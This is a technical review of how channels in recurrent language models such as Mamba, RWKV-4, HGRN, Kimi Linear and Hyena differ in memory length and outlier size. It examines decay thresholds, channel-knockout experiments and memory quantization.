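*LongMamba* suggests that it outperformed DeciMamba because it treats global and local channels differently. The comparison can't confirm this, because the methods also differ in which layers they change, how they score tokens and how many tokens they drop. A better control would apply LongMamba's filter to every channel.

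One experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers lowered the threshold in Mamba2-1.3B so that more channels counted as global. The best threshold, 0.05, gave an average of 17.34. A threshold of 0.00001 gave 14.87, which preserved nearly three-quarters of the improvement over the unmodified model. Leaving the faster channels alone therefore helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on choosing the best threshold.

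### The threshold does not mark a natural boundary

The researchers chose the threshold for each model by testing eleven values on LongBench-E and keeping the best. The LongBench-E scores are therefore biased somewhat upward, although the RULER tests used the same thresholds without further tuning. The chosen thresholds differ enormously between models, and converting them into half-lives shows how much the definition of "global" varies.

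| Model | Threshold | Training length | Half-life at the threshold | Half-life as a share of training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | $10^{-30}$ | 2,000 tokens | About 20 tokens | 1 percent |
| Zamba2-1.2B | $10^{-5}$ | 4,000 tokens | About 240 tokens | 6 percent |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 0.05 | 2,000 tokens | About 460 tokens | 23 percent |

A channel with a steady half-life of 20 tokens keeps only 0.1 percent of its contents after 200 tokens. In Mamba-1.4B, such a channel can still count as global, although it can't carry information across the 2,000-token training context. Some channels counted as global may instead keep information for a long time and erase it at a few tokens, which would also make the total fraction retained over the context tiny. The threshold can't distinguish these channels from ones that decay steadily.

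The initial values give another way to judge the thresholds. If the text didn't affect step sizes, a threshold of $10^{-30}$ would label about three-quarters of the channels in an untrained Mamba model as global. A Mamba-2 head meets the much stricter threshold of 0.05 only if the product of its step size and $|A|$ is below 0.0015. The initial ranges above allow products from 0.001 to 1.6, so few heads would meet this threshold at the start, and those that meet it after training have probably learned to remember for longer.

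If the channels formed two distinct groups, moving the threshold within the gap between them would not change any channel's label, so the test scores would stay the same. The researchers tried 16 thresholds in Mamba2-1.3B, corresponding to half-lives from about 535 down to 120 tokens. The scores changed at every step, even between 201 and 193 tokens. Unless the scores also vary between identical runs, at least one head lies between each pair of neighboring thresholds. This suggests a continuum, though the evidence is indirect.

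The published distributions don't show two groups either. Yamamoto and colleagues' histogram has its main peak near zero, but it counts state entries instead of channels and ignores step sizes. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) plots the difference between the largest and smallest decay factors in each channel. The difference is below 0.5 in more than 60 percent of channels, so the paper concludes that most channels can't have both very slow and very fast entries. But a small difference between decay factors can mean a large difference in memory length. Factors of 0.99 and 0.85 differ by only 0.14, yet they correspond to half-lives of about 69 and 4 tokens.

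In Mamba-2, the channels in a head share a decay, so they must be local or global together, and classifying channels amounts to classifying heads. LongMamba works as well in Mamba2-1.3B as in Mamba-1.4B, which suggests that it doesn't depend on each channel having its own memory length.

### Long memory is concentrated in a few layers

Memory length also depends on the layer. Ben-Kish and colleagues measured how far back a channel looks by averaging the distance from the last token to each earlier one, weighted by the size of the attention weight. In the 24-layer, 130-million-parameter model, layers 16 and 17 looked back furthest.

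The same two layers behaved unusually on texts longer than those in training. In most layers, the sum of the step sizes grew in proportion to the length of the text, as it would if the average step size stayed constant. In layers 16 and 17, the sum started small but grew exponentially, so the channels' average step size must have risen. This would have shortened their half-lives, although longer texts require a longer memory. A channel that is global on a text of 2,000 tokens can therefore become more local on a text of 16,000, with a half-life of fewer tokens.

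Yamamoto and colleagues prevented one layer at a time from writing to its memory, then had the model repeat a six-digit number from the beginning of a text after hundreds of tokens of filler. Accuracy dropped markedly when layer 0, 7, 13, 16 or 17 was blocked. With layer 17 blocked, it was zero even on texts of 600 tokens, and with layer 16 blocked, it was between 10 and 20 percent at 800 tokens. But blocking layer 0 also reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers note that a layer can be essential without storing the number over that distance, because later layers may need its output to process any text.

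Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, looked for individual channels with long memories in the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon Mamba. They gave it lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. The model did best on statements near the beginning and end of the list.

To find channels that might retain the first statements, they required more than 70 percent of a channel's state entries to keep at least 70 percent of their contents throughout the list. To pass, an entry needs a half-life of nearly twice the length of the list. This is far stricter than LongMamba's thresholds relative to the length of the text, although the lists were much shorter than LongMamba's training texts. Few channels met the requirement, and layer 17 had by far the most. (The number is a coincidence, since Falcon Mamba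 is a different and much deeper model.)

The researchers then erased the old contents of these channels while the model read the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. The model became much worse at recalling that statement, but doing the same to as many randomly chosen channels had little effect. In a smaller Mamba model, they had to intervene more broadly to get a strong effect.

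This shows that the model uses what its slow channels store. It is less clear whether these channels have a special role beyond being slow. Most randomly chosen channels would have lost the first statement by the end of the list, so erasing it earlier should make little difference. A stronger control would compare slow channels with other slow channels, or with channels that retained a similar amount of the first statement.

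The researchers identified the channels from a single sample input, so the classification may also change with the text. In a separate experiment, they found smaller average step sizes when a token recurred every few positions than when it recurred rarely. A channel could therefore pass the test on a repetitive list and fail it on ordinary prose.

### Blocking slow channels disrupts factual recall

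*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slow channels carry facts from one part of a sentence to another. It used 672 prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, and the model predicts the answer at the last token.

Because each channel has its own attention weights, the researchers could block information from the subject to the last token in some channels but not others. They did this in nine consecutive layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In each layer, they compared blocking the third of the channels with the largest values of $e^A$, which should forget most slowly, to blocking the third with the smallest.

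Blocking the slow third had much the same effect as blocking every channel, with a large drop in the later middle layers. Blocking the fast third had little or no effect. The pattern held in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon Mamba, and in smaller versions of the first two. It was also specific to information from the subject. Blocking the slow third and blocking the fast third had similar effects when the information came from the words describing the relation, from the first token or from the last token itself.

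But the ranking leaves out the step size. A channel with $A=-0.7$ and an average step size of 0.05 has a half-life of about 20 tokens. One with $A=-1$ and an average step size of 0.005 has a half-life of about 139 tokens, yet it is ranked as faster. In an untrained Mamba-1 model, the ranking would be meaningless because all channels have the same values of $A$. In a trained model, it separates channels by how training changed those values, and those changes may reflect more than memory length.

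The prompts are also short. A channel with a half-life of seven tokens could easily carry information from "Beats Music" to the end of the sentence, so the experiment doesn't test whether channels are global in LongMamba's sense. Endy and colleagues call the analysis correlational, but blocking channels is an intervention, and it shows that the slow third matters for these prompts. It doesn't show that slow decay is the reason, since those channels might also write more strongly or receive more information about the subject. Comparing the slow third with a randomly chosen third would have shown how unusual it is.

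### Fixed decays put both kinds of memory in every channel

Wang and colleagues proved that a token's influence on later outputs of a layer falls at least exponentially with distance if every decay factor is below 1. The largest decay factor sets the rate, so even a global channel has a limited range. They found the same exponential decline in Mamba models of several sizes, before and during training.

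The effect on a whole model can be severe. In one experiment, small models were trained to classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Replacing the last 32 pixels with noise reduced Mamba's accuracy from 67.4 to 12.6 percent, whereas replacing the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8 percent. The model gave its answer after the last pixel, so the last 32 were the most recent.

Very slow decay has a different cost. If every state entry forgets slowly, the memory becomes something like a running average, and its contents look similar from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues call this over-smoothing and prove that

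$$\max_{t,s}\lVert h_t-h_s\rVert_\infty \le \big(1-A_{\min}^{T-1}\big)\max_{t,s}\lVert b_t-b_s\rVert_\infty .$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $b_t$ is what the token contributes before the step size scales it, $A_{\min}$ is the smallest decay factor and $T$ is the number of tokens. For example, if every decay factor is at least 0.999 and there are 100 tokens, the memories at any two tokens differ by at most 9 percent of the largest difference between contributions.

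The proof assumes that the decay factor and the step size sum to at most 1, which isn't always true in Mamba's released code. For an entry with $A=-1$, a step size of 0.1 gives a decay factor of 0.905 and a sum of 1.005, and a step size of 2 gives a sum of about 2.14. The bound is therefore a guide to Mamba's behaviour at small step sizes and isn't guaranteed to hold for the model as a whole.

To avoid both problems, the researchers fixed one decay factor at 1, so its state entry keeps past inputs without decay, and another at 0, so its state entry holds only the current token. The model learns the remaining decay factors as usual. The researchers describe the two fixed entries as channels of the state matrix, but these are state entries, and every inner channel has both.

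They tested this on associative recall. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for lists of two lengths.

| Fixed decay factors | Layers | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 95.5 | 54.7 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

With two layers, the permanent entry accounted for all the improvement on the longer list. With four layers, the entry that holds only the current token also helped. Wang and colleagues didn't report a four-layer model with only the permanent entry, so the table doesn't show how much each entry contributed to the best result.

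These models retain information better without dividing their channels into local and global ones, because every channel has both a local and a global state entry. So in Mamba-1, the state entry is a more natural unit for describing memory length than the inner channel. LongMamba's classification averages over a channel's entries, so a channel with one slowly decaying entry and 15 quickly decaying ones can count as global.

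Other work disagrees about whether permanent memory is practical. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) argues that decay factors must average slightly below 1 to keep values in memory from growing out of control, and treats the resulting loss of information as a basic limit on very long texts. Wang and colleagues' fixed factor of 1 still worked on their recall task, but an entry that only accumulates could cause problems over much longer inputs. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) attributes Mamba-2's failures beyond its training length to an inability to forget, which is nearly the opposite of LongMamba's explanation. If each explanation is right for some heads, slowing the decay in every slow head would help some and harm others.

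## Do channels in RWKV, gated linear attention and Hyena also differ in memory length?

Memory length is easier to measure in RWKV-4 than in Mamba, because each RWKV-4 channel has one decay factor, which is the same at every token. Trained RWKV-4 channels differ widely in memory length, as do the key channels of Kimi Linear. It is harder to tell how much of this variation comes from training, because designers often build in a spread of memory lengths or start training with one.

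### RWKV-4 starts with slower channels in deeper layers

Peng and colleagues plotted the decay factors in each of the 12 layers of their smallest model, which has 169 million parameters and 768 channels per layer. Several factors in the last layers were at or very close to one, so those channels can carry information through the whole context. Many channels in the first layer had factors close to zero. Peng and colleagues suggest that these channels do local work such as parsing text, but a plot of decay factors can't confirm this. Even a channel with a decay factor of zero averages the two most recent tokens, because RWKV-4 doesn't apply any decay to the token just before the current one.

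So slow channels do gather in the deep layers, but many of them were there before training. RWKV-4 sets the starting decay of channel $i$, out of $d$ channels, from

$$x_i = -5 + 8\left(\frac{i}{d-1}\right)^{0.7+1.3\,l/(L-1)},$$

where $l$ is the layer, counted from zero, and $L$ is the number of layers. These values run from −5 to 3, while the decay parameter $w$ can't be negative, so $x_i$ is presumably the logarithm of $w$. The decay factor is then $e^{-e^{x_i}}$, which gives the following starting values.

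| Channel's position in the layer | First layer: decay factor | First layer: half-life | Last layer: decay factor | Last layer: half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 0.993 | 103 tokens | 0.993 | 103 tokens |
| One quarter of the way | 0.87 | 5 | 0.989 | 62 |
| Halfway | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 14 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

On this reading, 17 percent of first-layer channels and 54 percent of last-layer channels start with a half-life above ten tokens. A quarter of first-layer channels start with a decay factor below 0.01. An untrained model would therefore show much the same pattern as the published plot. Peng and colleagues describe the pattern as partly learned and partly a result of the initialization, which they chose because it speeds up training.

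The factors at or very near one are the best sign of learning. Before training, the slowest channel has a factor of 0.993 and keeps only 0.1 percent of its contents over the 1,024-token training context. A channel with a factor of 0.9999 would keep 90 percent. However, the two factors look almost the same on a plot that runs from zero to one, so it is unclear how many channels slowed that much during training.

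Another experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that deep layers do carry information forward. They gave a 24-layer model a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower and added noise to the tokens naming the tower. They then restored the original activations one layer and one token at a time and measured how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. Restoring layer 4 helped just after the model had read "The Eiffel", and layer 20 was mostly responsible for carrying the information to the later tokens. They tested only one sentence, and the information had to travel only a few tokens, which a channel with a half-life of ten tokens could easily cover. They also restored whole layers, so the experiment doesn't show which channels held the information.

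### HGRN forces upper layers to forget slowly

The Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Network (HGRN) makes the difference between layers a rule. Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023), in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, gave every channel a minimum decay factor that can only rise from one layer to the next. In layer $k$, the decay factor of channel $c$ is

$$\lambda_t^{k}[c] = \gamma^{k}[c] + \big(1-\gamma^{k}[c]\big)\,\mu_t^{k}[c].$$

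The model computes $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token, and $\gamma$ is the minimum. For each channel, the model learns one share per layer, and these shares add up to 1. The minimum in layer $k$ is the sum of the shares from layer 2 to layer $k$. In a four-layer model with equal shares, the minimums are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a top-layer channel has a half-life of at least 2.4 tokens. With 24 layers and equal shares, the half-life would be at least 16 tokens.

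The rule prevents fast forgetting in the upper layers but allows slow forgetting in the lower ones, where $\mu$ can still be close to 1. The shares are learned, so training determines how steeply the minimum rises. A channel with almost its whole share in the first layer has a minimum near zero throughout the model. What HGRN keeps depends on both depth and the input, because $\mu$ depends on the token, although the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) contrasts it with Mamba by saying that what Mamba keeps depends on the input and what HGRN keeps depends on depth.

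Qin and colleagues set a minimum so that lower layers would handle nearby words and upper layers distant ones. They also wanted to avoid slow learning in gates that have to stay close to 1, where the sigmoid function that produces $\mu$ is nearly flat. With a minimum of 0.9, a channel can reach a decay factor of 0.99 with $\mu = 0.9$, where the sigmoid is steeper. However, the minimum also scales down the effect of $\mu$, which roughly cancels the benefit of the steeper slope at that decay factor. The minimum may help more by giving channels a better starting point. When the sigmoid's input is zero, a channel with this minimum keeps 95 percent of its contents at each step, compared with 50 percent for a channel without one.

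*HGRN2* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) kept the rising minimum but gave the model a matrix-shaped memory, which moved the decay to the key axis. The resulting recurrence has the same form as gated linear attention, except that HGRN2 sets each key entry to one minus that channel's decay factor. A key channel that keeps 99 percent of its contents therefore receives a key entry of 0.01, so slow channels change little at any single token.

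At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, HGRN2 had a perplexity of 16.9, compared with 17.6 for gated linear attention. At 2.7 billion parameters, HGRN2 had 14.6 and gated linear attention had 15.5. The rising minimum may have contributed, but HGRN2 also ties the key to the decay and leaves out an output gate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum.

### Kimi Linear's key channels keep the same order across texts

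In gated linear attention and its relatives, the decay depends on the text, so measuring a channel's memory length requires averaging the decay over many tokens. Two groups have done this for Kimi Linear while looking for ways to store its memory in fewer bits. Both averaged the logarithm of the decay factor, which gives the constant decay factor that would shrink the memory by the same total amount.

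*DAMP* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that the average decay factors of key channels vary widely, from channels that lose their contents almost at once to ones that keep nearly everything. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured all 81,920 key channels in the model's 20 recurrent layers and ranked them by half-life on encyclopedia text. The ranking barely changed on web pages or on programming problems with the model's answers, with rank correlations of 0.991 and 0.982, where 1 means an identical order. *DAMP* found correlations of 0.994 and 0.999 when comparing mathematics with code and with general questions.

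A key channel's rate of forgetting relative to the others is therefore a lasting property of the channel, even though its decay changes from token to token. But both groups measured a trained model, so their results don't show whether training created the order or preserved one that existed before training.

Memory length can also vary widely within a model that has one decay per head rather than one per channel. Zhang and colleagues measured the average decay factor of each of the 960 heads in Qwen3.6-35B, which uses Gated DeltaNet. It was 0.376 at the 10th percentile (a half-life of about 0.7 tokens), 0.967 at the median (about 21 tokens) and 0.9996 at the 90th percentile (about 1,700 tokens).

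In models with the delta rule, half-lives calculated from decay alone are likely to be too long, because the rule's correction also erases old contents. Yao and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen3.8-27B, another Gated DeltaNet model, by adding one rounding error to the memory and following it for 7,936 further tokens. They compared a normal run with one in which the delta rule read from an exact copy of the memory, so the error decayed but was not corrected. Without the correction, the total squared error in the output was 27 times as large for a 6-bit rounding error and 19 times as large for an 8-bit one. The same update acts on stored contents, so a head with a half-life of 1,700 tokens may lose some of what it stores much sooner.

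### Rounding errors last longer in slow channels

Each time a model rounds its quantized memory, it adds a small error, and at the next token it multiplies that error by the same decay factor as the rest of the memory. If every rounding adds an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the total approaches

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-a}$$

for a decay factor of $a$. This is $2\varepsilon$ when $a = 0.5$ and $100\varepsilon$ when $a = 0.99$. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the typical totals are about $1.2\varepsilon$ and $7\varepsilon$.

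Rounding errors can also have the same sign for many tokens. Suppose a channel with a decay factor of 0.99 starts at zero, and each token adds 0.4 of a rounding step. Rounding to the nearest step returns the memory to zero after every token. Without rounding, the memory would grow to 40 rounding steps.

Yao and colleagues confirmed in Kimi Linear that channels with longer memory accumulate more error. They stored the model's memory in 6 bits and summed the squared error in each key channel over about 2,000 tokens. Half-life and accumulated error had a rank correlation of 0.80. The slowest-decaying quarter of the channels in each head accounted for 78.8 percent of the total error.

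Nazari and colleagues used decay to decide which parts of the memory to store more precisely. They started with 4 bits for every number and ranked the heads by average decay, or the key channels in models where these have separate decays. They then gave the slowest half 6 bits, for an average of 5. As a control, they gave the extra bits to a random half. The table shows the median increase in prediction error per token. (The 4-bit figures differ from those in the earlier rotation experiment, which used randomized rounding.)

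| Model | What they ranked | All at 4 bits | Random half at 6 bits | Slowest half at 6 bits | All at 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Heads | 0.400 | 0.203 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Gated linear attention | Key channels | 0.269 | 0.073 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Heads | 0.202 | 0.064 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Key channels | 0.266 | 0.108 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.5 | Heads | 0.825 | 0.267 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
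| Nemotron-H | Heads | 0.763 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Kimi Linear | Key channels | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

In gated linear attention, giving the extra bits to random channels achieved about three quarters of the improvement from using 6 bits everywhere, while giving them to the slowest channels achieved 98 percent. In Kimi Linear, random channels achieved 55 percent and the slowest channels 98 percent. Which channels get the extra bits therefore matters a great deal, though part of the drop from 0.269 to 0.009 comes from using more bits.

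This experiment shows that slow channels are sensitive to repeated rounding, but not that they hold more important or meaningful information. A slow channel filled with useless numbers would accumulate errors in the same way. Identical rounding also produces a larger total error in a slow channel than in a fast one, so a fair test of importance would add the same total error to each.

Yao and colleagues added errors of equal size to one key channel at a time and measured the effect on the head's next output. They compared channels stored with the same number of bits, after ranking them on separate text by the predicted effect of an error on the output. Errors in the top eighth of channels produced 117 times as much squared output error as those in the bottom eighth in Qwen3.8-27B, and 35 times as much in Kimi Linear. All the key channels in a Qwen head share one decay, so memory length can't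 explain the difference in that model. The difference depends largely on how strongly the queries weight each channel.

Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which key channels in Kimi Linear to store at higher precision. In each head, they stored 16 of the 128 key channels in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits, then tested the model on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

| How they chose the 16 channels | Correct answers (%) |
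|---|---|
| At random | 59.1 |
| Largest stored values | 60.4 |
| Slowest decay | 61.2 |
| Largest rounding error | 61.4 |
| Rounding error and decay combined | 62.9 |
| Full precision everywhere | 62.3 |

Decay alone was no better a guide than the size of a single rounding error. Using both gave the best choice, as expected if the harm from an error depends on its size and how long it lasts.

The damage also grows as the model generates more text. In Yao and colleagues' test of Kimi Linear with a 6-bit memory, the average increase in prediction error was 0.02 over the first 256 tokens after the prompt and 0.14 over the last 256 of 6,144. Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss from 8-bit storage on retrieval tasks with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and short answers. A long prompt therefore does less harm than a long answer, during which the model rounds its memory thousands of times.

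### Hyena's filters can be simple and long, or complex and short

A Hyena channel's memory length is the distance at which its filter weights become negligible, since the channel has no decay factor that gives the length directly. The rate at which the channel's window fades doesn't determine this distance, because the window also has a constant part that allows large weights on distant tokens.

Massaroli and colleagues compressed Hyena's filters into 16 state entries, but this is only indirect evidence about memory length, because the number of entries a filter needs measures its complexity rather than its length. A filter whose weights shrink by 0.1 percent per token has a half-life of 693 tokens, yet a single state entry can reproduce it. A filter that picks out only the token eight places back has a short reach but needs eight state entries to store the tokens in between. Their finding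 that filters became simpler during training therefore doesn't show whether they became shorter or longer.

The compressed filters make Hyena easier to compare with Mamba. Each of a filter's 16 terms fades at its own rate, so a compressed Hyena channel can combine short and long memories, much as a Mamba-1 channel can with its 16 state entries. A single half-life would therefore describe either channel poorly.

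In StripedHyena 2, the type of layer limits memory length. Whatever the model learns, every channel in a layer with 7 filter weights can use only the current token and the six before it, although ten such layers stacked together can carry information across 60 tokens. Training can produce long memories within a single layer only if that layer has full-length filters. An equal mix of short, medium and long filters performed slightly better than long filters everywhere in Ku and colleagues' comparison. This suggests that a variety of memory lengths is useful for DNA, though the designers built in this variety by choosing the filter lengths.

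### What came from design, initialization and training

| Model | Fixed by the design | Set before training | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | A step size for each channel | A hundredfold spread in step size | Some state entries have values of $A$ slower than any starting value |
| RWKV-4 | One constant decay for each channel | A wide spread, with more slow channels in deep layers | Some decay factors at or very near one |
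| HGRN | A minimum decay factor that can't fall with depth | – | The model learns how steeply the minimum rises |
| Kimi Linear | A decay for each key channel that depends on the text | Not measured separately | A stable order in the finished model, of unknown origin |
| Hyena | A fading window for each channel | Different fading rates | Filters become simpler, which leaves their length open |
| StripedHyena 2 | A maximum filter length for each layer type | – | The model learns the weights within that length |

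The evidence that training itself separates channels by memory length is weaker than the spread in trained models suggests. For RWKV-4, a direct test would start every layer with the same set of decays and check whether the slow channels were still concentrated in the deep layers. For Kimi Linear, comparing the ranking of the key channels before and after training would be enough. If the ranking barely changed, a channel's rank would mostly reflect its initial value.

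## Where do outlier channels appear in Mamba, and what happens when they are removed?

Mamba's channels differ in the size of their values as well as in how long they retain information. A few residual-stream channels and a few inner channels hold values far larger than the rest. Zeroing the residual-stream outliers where each block reads the stream leaves a small Mamba model doing little better than guessing. Most of the evidence comes from engineers trying to store Mamba's numbers in 8 bits, which outlier channels make harder.

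### One large channel makes rounding coarser for the rest

An 8-bit integer can represent the whole numbers from −127 to 127. To store a vector in this form, a quantizer divides every channel by the same step $s$ and rounds:

$$\bar{x}_c = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{x_c}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max_c |x_c|}{127}.$$

If the largest value is 127, the step is 1. A channel with values between −1 and 1 then has only three possible stored values, so 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1. Without the channel that contains the 127, the step could be 1/127, and the small channel would have 255 possible values.

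Giving each channel its own step would solve this, but it would slow down matrix multiplication. Each output is a sum over channels, so a GPU would have to rescale every term before adding. With a shared step, it can add up products of integers and multiply the total by $s$ once at the end.

The quantizer can either compute a static step from sample texts and keep it fixed, which is fast, or compute a dynamic step for each new input, which is more accurate but takes extra computation.

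### Zeroing the outliers

Pierro and Abreu (2024) published the first study of outlier channels in Mamba, *Mamba-PTQ*. They counted a channel as an outlier if its largest absolute value was more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean. They examined the inputs to the four matrix multiplications in each block of a 130-million-parameter model run on encyclopedia text. Fewer than 1 percent of channels were outliers in three of these inputs, and almost none were in the fourth, which the block uses to compute its step sizes. They saw similar patterns in larger models. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which has 5,120 inner channels per block, 1 percent would be about 51 channels.

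They then set the outlier channels to zero and tested the 130-million-parameter model on six tasks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers and the percentage on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

| Where they zeroed the outliers | Kind of channel | LAMBADA | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 44.25 | 52.64 |
| Input to the block's first matrices | Residual | 0 | 39.37 |
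| Input to the matrix that computes $B$, $C$ and the compressed step sizes | Inner, after the short convolution | 26.88 | 46.71 |
| Compressed numbers that set the step sizes | Neither | 44.25 | 51.91 |
| Input to the output matrix | Inner, after the scan and gate | 32.45 | 50.83 |
| All four places | Both | 0 | 40.03 |

Zeroing all the outliers lowered the smaller model's average by 12.61 percentage points. It lowered the 2.8-billion-parameter model's average by 17.49 points, from 68.46 to 50.97 percent, and its LAMBADA accuracy from 69.24 to 7.45 percent. Guessing would score about 37.5 percent on average, because five of the tasks are multiple choice. The smaller model therefore lost about five-sixths of its advantage over guessing, and the larger one lost a little over half.

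In the smaller model, essentially all of the effect comes from the residual channels. Their outliers were mostly consistent across layers, as expected if every block reads the same stream. Outliers among the inner channels showed no regular pattern across layers. So the outliers with the largest causal effect are in the residual stream, where no axis is algebraically special.

The HellaSwag scores in the average look unreliable. Zeroing the outliers in the step-size path left accuracy unchanged on four of the other tasks but lowered HellaSwag from 35.25 to 30.80 percent. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, storing the weight matrices in 8 bits lowered HellaSwag from 59.11 to 44.91 percent but LAMBADA by only half a point. The baseline probably used a different scoring rule from the other rows. The conclusion holds without HellaSwag, since the average still drops by 13.2 and 17.6 points.

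A larger problem is that Pierro and Abreu report no control using either randomly chosen channels or the random directions of similar size that the causal test calls for. Random channels alone would be too weak a control, because an outlier channel makes up much more of a vector's length than an ordinary channel does.

Zeroing a channel removes both its variation across tokens and its average value, which the model may need as a constant. Nazari and colleagues separated the two effects in their 1.3-billion-parameter models by altering the largest residual channel at the input to the sequence mixer. In an ordinary attention model, zeroing the channel raised perplexity by 2,765 percent, but replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity by only 7.9 percent. In a model with the same recurrence as Kimi Delta Attention, the increases were 9.9 and 1.7 percent.

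Nearly all the damage in the attention model therefore came from losing a constant. The drops in Mamba could have the same cause, and replacing its outliers with their averages would test this. If the cause is the same, the channels would pass a causal test based on zeroing but would have no readable meaning, because a constant is the same for every text.

### Small inputs to the scan, large outputs

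*Quamba* (Chiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined the inner channels on either side of the scan more closely. The values entering the scan were usually below 10, while some of those leaving it exceeded 100. The largest outputs came from layers near the end of the model. In the transformers used for comparison, the inputs and outputs of attention were relatively smooth, and the outliers were inside the MLP.

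Rounding either the scan's input or its output to 8 bits did more harm than rounding any other vector in the block. The output is hard to round because it contains extreme values. The input's values are smaller, but Chiang and colleagues suggest that the input is sensitive because Mamba also computes $B$, $C$ and the step sizes from it, so an error there can change what the scan writes, how much it forgets and what it reads.

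Errors in the input also stay in the memory and add up in channels with slow decay, as rounding errors do in a quantized memory. Chiang and colleagues prove a limit on the total error, but their proof assumes that input errors don't change the decay or write strength. They suspect that these changes are the main effect of input errors.

Most of the harm from rounding the scan's input comes from losing small values. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, LAMBADA accuracy was 67.51 percent when the scan's input stayed at full precision and the rest of the model used 8 bits. Rounding the input to 8 bits with a static step size lowered accuracy to 55.71 percent. Rounding each input value to the nearest power of 2 instead restored it to 67.51 percent. Powers of 2 are close together near zero and far apart at large values, so the large inputs evidently don't need much precision.

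Clipping is a remedy that takes less compute. It replaces any value above a cap with the cap. The table shows LAMBADA accuracy for different caps on the scan's input.

| Share of input values clipped | 130 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percent | 40.6 | 65.5 |
| 0.01 percent | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 percent | 36.4 | 66.5 |
| 1 percent | 10.8 | 58.9 |

Without quantization, the two models scored 44.2 and 69.1 percent. The small model lost most of its accuracy when the largest 1 percent of inputs were clipped, even though clipping only reduced those values. The large values therefore carry information that the model needs. But clipping acts on single values, which may be spread over many channels and tokens, so this experiment doesn't test whether particular channels matter.

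Chen and Hemani (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, avoid clipping by using a standard quantization step for ordinary values, one a quarter as large for small values, and one four times as large for outliers. They tested only the 130-million-parameter model, in a simulation of hardware that doesn't yet exist. Average accuracy on six tasks was 0.22 to 0.83 points higher than with the clipping method, depending on how they chose the standard step. In one setting, LAMBADA accuracy was 44.56 percent, slightly above the unquantized model's 44.24 percent, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

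### How the scan can widen the gap between channels

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *MambaQuant* that the scan amplifies outliers because it repeatedly multiplies each channel's memory by decay factors, making channels with higher values grow and those with lower values shrink. In Mamba, this multiplication can't make any stored value grow, because the decay factors are below 1. But it does compound relative differences, because values in a channel with fast decay shrink far more over many tokens than values in one with slow decay.

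How large a channel becomes also depends on how much it writes. Suppose a state entry receives the same input $u$ at every token, with a constant step size and a constant $B$. Under the rule in Mamba's released code, the entry settles at

$$h = \frac{\Delta B u}{1-e^{-\Delta|A|}}.$$

The table gives the result for three entries with $B=u=1$.

| $\Delta$ | $A$ | Half-life | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
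| 0.1 | −1 | 7 tokens | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 69 tokens | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 69 tokens | 10.05 |

The last two entries forget at the same rate, but one becomes ten times as large as the other. A small step size slows both forgetting and writing, so the two effects nearly cancel. A small $|A|$ slows only forgetting, so the state grows larger. A channel with a long memory therefore isn't necessarily an outlier, and the scan can turn equal inputs into very unequal outputs. In Mamba-2, all channels in a head share one step size and one $A$, so this mechanism can create differences between heads but not within a head.

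### The same channels stay large on different texts

Chiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Quamba2*, tested whether outliers stay in the same place. They sorted the inner channels in the last block of a Mamba-2 model with 8 billion parameters by the largest value each reached on a set of sample texts. The channels kept that order when the model read a new text. The large values in $B$ and $C$ also stayed in place. In this model, $B$ and $C$ each consist of eight groups of 128 entries, and only a few groups had large values, the same ones across tokens and texts.

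They also point out that the scan preserves the order of the channels, so channel 12 of the input becomes channel 12 of the output. This is because the scan treats each channel separately. But the largest channel in the input isn't necessarily the largest in the output, especially if the channels being compared are in heads that forget at different rates.

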